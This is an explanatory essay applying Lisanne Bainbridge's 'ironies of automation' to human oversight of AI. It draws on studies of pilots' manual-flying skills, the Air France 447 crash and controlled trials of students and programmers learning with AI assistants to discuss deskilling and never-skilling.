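# The ironies of automation and the supply of experts able to oversee AI

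## What are the ironies of automation, and why do they concern the next generation?

The "ironies of automation" are problems that arise when a machine takes over a task and a person stays on to supervise it. The phrase comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, she argued that automation can add to operators' problems, because they keep the hardest parts of the job and lose the routine work that kept them good at it. Papers on medicine, programming and cybersecurity now apply the same reasoning to their fields, where people increasingly check work produced by AI systems.

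Oversight means noticing that an automated system has gone wrong, finding out why, and correcting, stopping or replacing its work. Auditing is the same activity after the fact. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a similar definition in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and point out that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a primary safeguard and that chatbot companies tell users to check the answers. These arrangements work only if overseers have some unaided competence, meaning what a person can do on a task without the AI. People have usually gained that competence by doing the work that AI now takes over.

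### The argument of 1983

Bainbridge wrote mainly about the process industries, where operators in a control room keep a continuous process on target, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think of the operator as unreliable will try to eliminate the operator. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot think how to automate, which amount to "an arbitrary collection of tasks", perhaps with no support for any of them.

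After a task is automated, the operator usually still has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies that compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one level to another. The experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while under the inexperienced ones it oscillated around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing and of how much to adjust. A formerly experienced operator who has been watching an automated plant may therefore now be an inexperienced one, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction. Manual takeover also tends to come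 when something has already gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge of the process, and this part of the argument bears most directly on education. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often; Bainbridge asked her readers to think of a school subject in which they had passed an exam and which they had not thought about since. Knowledge of this kind also "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Learners taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning, and will not remember much of it, because they have never had to recall it during the task. She cited no experiment for the word "only", and how strong that word should be is a large part of the current dispute about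 learning with AI.

The operator must also know the current state of the plant. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly hasn't had that time and makes decisions with very little information.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having the operator call a supervisor does not help much either, since a supervisor who also lacks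 practice will be no better at taking over.

If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. Even an operator who never tires and forgets nothing then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough in that setting, the operator has no sound basis for accepting one decision and rejecting another. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

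This step carries over to AI only in part. Bainbridge assumed a decision that somebody could write out as rules. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, does not follow written rules of this kind, and Mitchell and colleagues add that long passages of text or code often have no single correct answer to check against. In that respect, the person overseeing AI is worse off than the plant operator. But much of what AI produces can wait an hour or a week to be checked, and Bainbridge ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. An auditor with a week to spare avoids the difficulty of checking in real time, at least until the volume of output brings the pressure back, but the work still requires knowledge that someone must have acquired.

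She did not oppose automation, and reported simulator work in which people did better with manual control when handling a single loop but better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that seemed laughable, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

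Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. In a plant that raises alarms all day, operators get constant experience of controlling the process and thinking about it, but they get almost none where the automatic system hardly ever needs help. Anyone who set training budgets by counting past failures would therefore spend the least on training for these systems.

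### Later generations

Bainbridge wrote that there was some concern that automated systems monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She gave no data for this and did not develop it, but it follows from the rest of her argument. If people learn a process only by running it, those who ran it by hand before it was automated have knowledge that will fade, and those who came afterwards had no way to get it. A first generation of supervisors can therefore make an automated system look safer than it is. While they are still there, an employer sees competent oversight and may credit the automated system for it, although the supervisors learned their skills by running the process manually.

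The same reasoning applies outside process plants. Most skilled occupations have an expert pipeline, the sequence of schooling, supervised practice and junior work that turns beginners into experts, and AI can now do some of the work at every stage. Schools are arguably the most exposed. When a plant is automated, its owners still get a product they want, which can be weighed against the lost practice. Pupils write essays and solve equations only for the practice, so a pupil who hands the work to an AI system loses the practice and gets a product that nobody needs.

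Trainee doctors learn through apprenticeship, taking on progressively harder cases under supervision. Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, warn that trainees who regularly receive solutions from AI may miss the cases that would have taught them to diagnose. In a survey cited in *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), 85.5% of graduate medical trainees reported using AI tools for clinical decision support, academic writing and research, while 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI.

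The same worry applies to entry-level commercial work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Bainbridge's sentence about later generations and applies it to people who test computer systems for weaknesses. The worry is that a cohort will be able to operate powerful AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) but lack the knowledge to debug one when it fails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also starts from Bainbridge, and proposes that software which divides work between people and AI agents should track what junior staff can do and reserve for them the tasks at the edge of their ability. Such a rule is needed only if ordinary cost-cutting would otherwise take those tasks away from juniors.

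Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a similar concern among its own experienced staff, some of whom feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. It calls this the "paradox of supervision", which is the same argument Bainbridge made: using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may decline if people use it too much.

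All these warnings are extrapolations. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for people who perform ultrasound scans, says that trainees who learn only with AI might never be able to recognise its errors, but also that there is no direct evidence of lost skill among ultrasound operators.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Writers on medical education have given names to three separate harms. Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Bainbridge's rusty operator is an example, and a possible modern one is the experienced colonoscopist who finds fewer polyps once the AI is off. (Bainbridge herself used the word of jobs, meaning work that had shrunk to monitoring. The newer usage is about people.)

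Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that might explain a new patient's symptoms. If AI drafts that list every time, a trainee never practises making one and may never learn how.

Mis-skilling is learning a machine's errors, as when a trainee picks up a false diagnostic rule from an AI explanation and keeps using it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, sees evidence of it in clinicians who abandon a correct judgement after bad advice from AI. That evidence seems insufficient, because a clinician who defers to AI on one case may still reason well on the next. To establish mis-skilling, a researcher would have to show that the error persists without the AI.

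Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) defined all three terms in one sentence of *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August. They cited a source for that sentence, so the grouping may be older. Greengrass credits it to Berzin and Topol (2025), whose short article *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* appeared in *The Lancet* in October.

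Deskilling and never-skilling can look identical in a single test without AI, since the person fails in either case. Greengrass expects the difference to show when the person tries to learn the skill afterwards. Memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, even when they can no longer recall or recognise it. A doctor who once had the skill should therefore regain it faster than one who never formed it can learn it, though this prediction has yet to be tested in clinicians. Greengrass also argues that never-skilling can affect senior doctors, because a doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease is a novice with respect to that disease. Unfamiliar cases are also the ones on which doctors are likely to want most help from AI.

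### Four reasons an overseer fails

When a person lets an AI error through, the cause may be any of four things, and they call for different responses.

- The overseer has not followed the situation. Researchers on automation call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge's manual operators avoided it by arriving early for their shift, and an overseer who has it needs time and information.
- The overseer defers to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic aid's output, or its silence, when one's own judgement or the evidence points the other way. Mitchell and colleagues describe a neighbouring habit, approval fatigue, in people who must repeatedly give an AI agent permission to continue and who stop paying close attention to what they approve.
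- The overseer has lost the skill. Refresher practice may bring it back.
- The overseer never had the skill, and needs the whole training that the machine displaced.

A count of missed errors doesn't show why people missed them. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. Some of those students may have known better and deferred, and others may not have had the knowledge to object. One way to find out is to give people the same cases without the AI and with enough time. Those who had only deferred or lost track should then do well, while those without the skill should still fail. Greengrass's relearning test could in principle separate people who forgot the skill from people who never learned it.

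Even a fully trained expert can fail through inattention or deference, though better displays or working procedures may reduce both. The discussion below focuses on lost skill and skill never acquired, which affect whether there will be experts at all. A profession can refresh its veterans' skills while they are still working, but it can train people who never learned those skills only while it has teachers who did.

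## What happened to pilots' skills when cockpits were automated?

Airlines have been automating cockpits since the late 1970s, so aviation has the longest record of what happens to skilled people who supervise a machine. On a modern airliner, a flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, an autopilot moves the controls, and an alerting system checks the instruments for faults. The pilots program these systems, monitor them and take over when necessary. They still fly by hand sometimes, usually for takeoff and the last part of a landing. Airlines also test them regularly in simulators, so researchers can measure, to within a few knots or feet, how well they fly with the automation off.

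### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined which flying skills survive prolonged use of automation. They built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, tracking which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was. Airline pilots don't stop flying, though, and Casner's team thought that watching the computer navigate might be enough to maintain these mental skills.

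Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, averaging 17,844 flying hours, flew a full simulator at a NASA research center. Each flew with a copilot who worked for the experimenters and carried out requests but gave no advice. All 16 had practiced flying on basic instrument readings during their original training, but only two still sometimes did so without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls). None ever practiced navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

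The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with full automation, 11 when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7 when they flew by hand without it. Those differences were not statistically significant, and only one pilot went off course. Pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, the busy climb away from an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

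The pilots did worse at navigating without the computer. Nearly all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Casner told Inside Science that the pilot has to build a picture and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

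The experimenters also switched off the alerting system, without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
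| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but often failed to act on it. When the altimeter or heading indicator was faulty, they could find a correct reading elsewhere in the cockpit, yet all five pilots who did not look at the other altimeters left their altitude. During the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one of them set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better on any of the three faults, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar failures.

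About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots habitually stop following the flight when the computer is navigating, and so lose the skill. The correlations also fit a simpler explanation, that pilots make more mistakes while their minds are wandering, which would be an out-of-the-loop problem rather than a lost skill.

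The main weakness of the study is that it tested each pilot only once, after years of automated flying, and had no comparison group of pilots who had avoided automation. It shows which tasks pilots now do badly, but the conclusion that they used to do them better is inferred from what they reported about their training, and three of the 16 did not report much initial practice with puzzling instruments. This inference is more plausible because the results agree with those of the 1971 experiment, which tested the same people before and after. A wrong heading and a speed error of 10 knots are also not on the same scale, so which skills "held up better" depends partly on where the experimenters set the limits.

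### Recent practice and career experience

If skill fades with disuse, pilots who have recently flown by hand should do better than pilots who haven't, whatever their total experience. Ebbatson (2009) tested this on 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline for his Cranfield University doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. The pilots had just passed their annual licence check in the simulator and stayed for an extra half hour. They had to follow the radio beams that mark the path to the runway in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Cloud then hid the runway, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. Ebbatson and three colleagues published the main experiment as a journal article in 2010.

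An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak, though all of them had recently met the licensing standard. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15 of them about whether the pilot belonged in the weak group.

Total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month correlated with twelve measures, after Ebbatson controlled for total hours. The clearest link was with airspeed on the approach, which varied less among pilots with more recent practice (a correlation of −0.44). Career hours in older, less automated aircraft correlated with six measures, all of which described how the pilot moved the controls rather than how accurately the aircraft flew. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience.

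The evidence for this is weaker than a count of twelve against six suggests. The probabilities in his tables match one-sided tests for recent practice but two-sided tests for career hours. A one-sided test looks only for an effect in the expected direction, so it accepts weaker correlations as significant. If all the tests were two-sided, about five of the twelve correlations would remain significant, against six for career hours. The airspeed result would be one of the five, and it matters in practice because poor speed control is a factor in many fatal accidents that investigators attribute to manual handling.

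Pilots also choose, to some extent, how much they fly by hand, and the better ones may do it more often because of their skill.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) avoided much of this problem in *Flying the Needles* by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. The airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 captains and first officers from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, while the long-haul first officers averaged 2.4 and the long-haul captains 3.5. However, the long-haul captains had nearly 15,000 flying hours, compared with about 3,400 for the short-haul first officers.

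The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, with the autopilot and flight director unavailable for the last eight minutes. The fleet they flew in was the strongest predictor of how far they deviated from the ideal path, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

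The long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots a simulated A320, a much smaller aircraft. In *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge that the effects of aircraft type and amount of practice could be confounded, but argue that Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike. Their argument seems reasonable, but the aircraft could still have had some effect. An ideal comparison would test both groups in the same simulator, after training them on that aircraft.

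*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) gives a better idea of how much the difference matters. It tested 57 pilots, probably a subset of the same group, against the limits in the licensing rules. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded a limit, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The groups differed in age and experience as well as practice. The first officers' latest simulator sessions had reportedly included manual flying, while the captains' had concentrated on operational decisions, so the captains may have lacked manual practice both on regular flights and in the simulator.

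Two smaller studies had similar results. For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic maneuvers without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline transport licence. In a 1995 simulator experiment, Veillette found that pilots accustomed to automated aircraft deviated significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots who were not. Ebbatson recommended that the next study follow the same airline pilots as they move from manual to automated aircraft, but nobody in this literature has done so.

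### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was resting, and the two copilots were at the controls.

In presenting its final report, the French accident investigation bureau, BEA (2012), said that the flying pilot's inputs then destabilized the aircraft. It found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, noticed the deviation from the flight path late, did not recognize the approach to a stall (in which the wings lose lift), and never diagnosed the stall itself. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which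 it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected and before the captain returned.

The investigators' findings suggest that this accident was closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, although many people treat it as the standard example of pilots who had forgotten how to fly. Among the factors that explained the crew's behavior, BEA listed a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The copilots were experienced and had valid licences, but airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so they had little chance to learn hand-flying at that altitude on the job, and nobody had taught it to them. Their hand-flying was part of the problem, but FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as attributing the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock, which the lack of training amplified.

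Several causes had nothing to do with the pilots' skill. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient, and the European regulator had studied the icing incidents and decided not to require replacement. The aircraft also did not directly display its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which would have helped the crew recognize the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

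The simulator results of Casner and colleagues also make it harder to blame the accident on two unusually weak pilots. When their 747 pilots lost all reliable airspeed readings, 15 of 16 set off the stall warning at least once, although nearly all had worked out what was wrong. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, the essential step that the Air France crew failed to take in time, but only five added thrust. The pilots were taking part in a simulator experiment, without the shock of a real emergency.

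In 2008, the year before Air France 447 crashed, a flight control computer on a Qantas A330 malfunctioned in cruise and pitched the nose down. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their handling of the aircraft, as Ebbatson recounts. So pilots of highly automated aircraft can keep their manual flying skills, and it seems fair to attribute part of the Air France 447 crash to a gap in training that the airline and its regulator could have closed.

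### Regulators and the missing count

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flight in everyday operations and training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). Later that year, a working group from government and industry recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practice those skills (Gan and Gan, 2026). A draft report for the FAA from that autumn, seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, identified reliance on automation as the largest threat to flight safety but also acknowledged that automation had made airline travel much safer overall (Newton, 2013, *Reliance on autopilot is now the biggest threat to flight safety*).

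In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how the FAA had followed up after encouraging manual flying three years earlier. The auditors found no process to ensure that pilots who had learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. They also found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

US rules require airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, but that is probably too few to maintain the skill. The long-haul captains in the German study made about ten landings in 90 days, and a quarter of them still flew outside the licensing limits.

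Some pilots told Ebbatson that hand-flying was a "catch 22", since they risked straying outside operating limits if they switched the automation off and losing the skill if they didn't. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from a publisher for the training industry, reports that pilots still avoid manual flying for fear of triggering alerts in the software that monitors flight data. Most respondents also considered simulator training insufficient without practice on real flights. The article cites a data analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots used excessive, back-and-forth rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. That number cannot show a decline without an earlier figure, or one from pilots who hand-fly more often. It does suggest that airlines already record data they could use to measure manual skill on ordinary flights,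 provided pilots did not expect to be punished for the results.

### Pilots who never flew without automation

All of this evidence concerns pilots who learned to fly by hand, because flight schools teach manual flying before automation. The industry has deliberately avoided training pilots without that stage, so the evidence cannot show what would happen to a generation that skipped it.

Some pilots have spent almost their whole airline careers in automated aircraft, and their results are fairly encouraging. The short-haul first officers in the 2016 study were about 30 years old, less than six years out of flight school, and had done most of their flying on the highly automated A320. Most of them stayed within licensing limits that older and far more experienced captains exceeded. Many of the senior pilots in Ebbatson's sample had also flown little but automated aircraft, and hours in older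 types made no detectable difference to how accurately pilots flew. This suggests that later generations can acquire the skill from a few years of thorough training and keep it through frequent use, without first flying a manual airliner for a decade.

Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots first master the skills, and could stop holding if future training puts less emphasis on hand-flying or instrument scanning. Haslbeck and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the required hours of manual training shrink with each new type of aircraft, to save costs. The effect of such a cut would be hidden at first, because pilots who learned under the old syllabus would still have the skills, as Bainbridge's former manual operators did.

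### How far the comparison with AI goes

The aviation result that applies best to overseeing AI is that thinking skills seem to fade sooner than physical ones. People who oversee AI rarely need manual skill. They mostly need to follow a system's work and diagnose its errors, which is close to what the 747 pilots did badly. If that pattern carries over, the worrying results about diagnosis are more relevant to programmers and doctors than the reassuring results about hand-flying. The finding that long experience gives limited protection would also apply to senior staff, whom employers tend to regard as the safe choice for checking AI's work.

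Like pilots, programmers have reason to be reluctant to practice. A programmer who turns off the AI to stay in practice works more slowly and will look less productive to a manager who counts output.

In other respects flying is a much easier case. Its tasks are bounded. An approach has a correct path, instruments record every deviation from it, and examiners who watch the same flight mostly agree on how good it was. No comparable measure exists for whether someone has properly reviewed a legal brief or a large change to a program, so a decline in that skill would be harder to detect. Aviation also has simulators realistic enough that regulators accept them for licence checks, though even these did not prepare the 747 pilots for unfamiliar instrument faults.

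Aviation has a regulator that can stop an unqualified person from working. Every pilot in these studies had to demonstrate manual flying to get a licence and again at regular checks. Most programmers never take such a test, and no rule requires their employers to have them write code unaided. Flying is also unusual in that normal schedules provide some practice, since short-haul crews land several times a week. Where AI can do a whole task, people will practise it unaided only if someone decides to pay for that practice.

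## Do learners still acquire a skill when AI does the basic tasks?

Experiments with students and programmers give some evidence about people who have automation from their first lesson, which aviation cannot. Researchers let some participants use an AI system while practising something new, then test everyone without it. Participants who let the AI produce the answers have often learned less than those who worked without it, while those who used it for hints or explanations have mostly learned about as much. Some trials found no difference, and a few found that AI helped.

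### Mathematics students in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions during the fall of 2023, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic that the class had already studied. Students then worked through practice problems, and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted toward students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

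- The control classes used their notes and textbook and had no devices.
- The "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window connected to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Its instructions told it to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same chat window, but teachers had supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The instructions told the model to ask for the student's own work first, give small hints, and never reveal the full solution.

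The main analysis covered 839 students and excluded honors classes and students who had not completed a survey. The brackets below show approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control, average score | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot, compared with control | +14 points (8 to 20) | −5 points (−10 to −1) |
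| Hint-giving tutor, compared with control | +36 points (30 to 42) | −0.4 points (−3 to +2) |

In relative terms, the chatbot group did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on the exam. The exam loss was 5 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is real but modest. Its exact size is uncertain. The simpler, preregistered comparison gave a loss of 3.5 points, and the other analyses gave losses of between 4 and 7.

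The hint-giving tutor removed the loss. Its students scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook but no better on the exam, although they believed they had done better. Students with the plain chatbot did not realize that they had learned less. A teacher could not have ranked the three groups correctly from their practice scores or from the students' own judgments.

The chatbot could have done harm by teaching students wrong methods (mis-skilling) or by letting them skip the work. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If students had absorbed its faulty reasoning, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this, though there was a weak sign of it for arithmetic mistakes. Most students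 seem to have been copying. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes lowered their scores about as much as its logical ones, though the arithmetic mistakes should have been easier to catch. In the last session, 62% of the chatbot group's opening messages either asked for the answer or repeated the question, while the most common opening message to the tutor was a student's own attempt.

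Newer models make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics. That would presumably raise students' practice scores further, but it would not make up for the practice they skipped.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers and more than half with at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They were experienced programmers but beginners with Trio, much like Greengrass's senior doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease.

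Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write a complete and correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs. The researchers chose these topics because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code.

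The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports the gap as 17%. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The sample was small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both programs and four of the 26 people in the other group did not. The gap was widest on the questions about finding bugs, but that comparison was not planned in advance.

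The trial does not show that AI makes people slower and dumber. The AI group was slightly quicker on average, and someone who learned less about Trio in one sitting has not lost any general ability. The blogger Goedecke complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the trial as proof of both claims.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

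| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
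| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants chose these patterns themselves, and each row describes two to seven people. Curious or able programmers may both ask better questions and score better, so we cannot conclude from the table that a person who delegates would learn more if told to ask for explanations. Still, the two people with the highest average score began in almost the same way as the four who delegated everything, and differed in what they asked afterwards. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

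In the first of two early pilot studies, about a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Trials that trust people to work without AI may therefore understate AI's effect.

### Other trials, including the contrary ones

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar loss. In its first experiment, 354 people solved 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. On those three, that group did worse and skipped problems more often. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests that they did not want to try, and part of the loss may have been in willingness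 rather than knowledge. An overseer needs both, but willingness might return quickly.

The effect was smaller and less certain in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles unaided, then with expensive AI, cheap AI or no AI, then unaided again. The number of puzzle items they solved per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. The difference between no AI and cheap AI was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. Even if the difference is real, people with cheap AI still improved about two-thirds as much as people without AI.

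*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines everyday schoolwork, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI could easily answer with those it could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that students spent less time on the problems and learned less. The comparison is clever, but no one assigned students to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. FutureEd, an education think tank, notes that the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

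Other trials found no harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes a 2023 study in which 69 novices aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions, some of them with a code-writing model. The AI group did better during training (by 1.67 standard deviations) and about the same on an unaided test straight afterwards (−0.05). A week later, the groups differed marginally (by 0.41) on a test of modifying code. The survey also covers an experiment by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering, a subject they had never studied. Students who used AI with a structured way of asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only the lecture slides. Those who used AI without that structure scored about the same as the slides-only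 group.

Franco's result is consistent with the Turkish one, because AI can displace practice only if the learner would otherwise have practised. The Turkish control group was solving problems, but Franco's was reading slides, and asking a chatbot questions is probably at least as good a way to learn as that.

Trials of purpose-built tutors have the same comparison problem. Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested a tutoring model with 165 students at five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that students who had the model's support solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had only human tutors. This is unusually good evidence that learning carried over to new material, but the developers ran the trial and call it exploratory, and it had no group that practised alone.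 *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a study of 274 participants that did include a group without help. Only participants who received ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than that group, but the difference between ChatGPT's hints and human-written ones was not significant.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a study by the developers of a structured learning system, found larger immediate gains with the system than with a plain assistant (d = 0.56, interval 0.10 to 1.05). The system's advantage over an AI instructed to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been zero. Together with the Turkish result, this suggests that how a system responds to learners matters at least as much as whether they have AI at all.

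### Why working out an answer teaches more than reading one

One of the Turkish practice problems asked for the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. To solve it, a student has to recall that parallel lines have the same slope, find that the slope is 2/3, use the slope and the point to write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), and rearrange it into 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The student will need all of these steps to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers on the exam. A student who asks the chatbot for the answer can write down the final equation without doing any of them.

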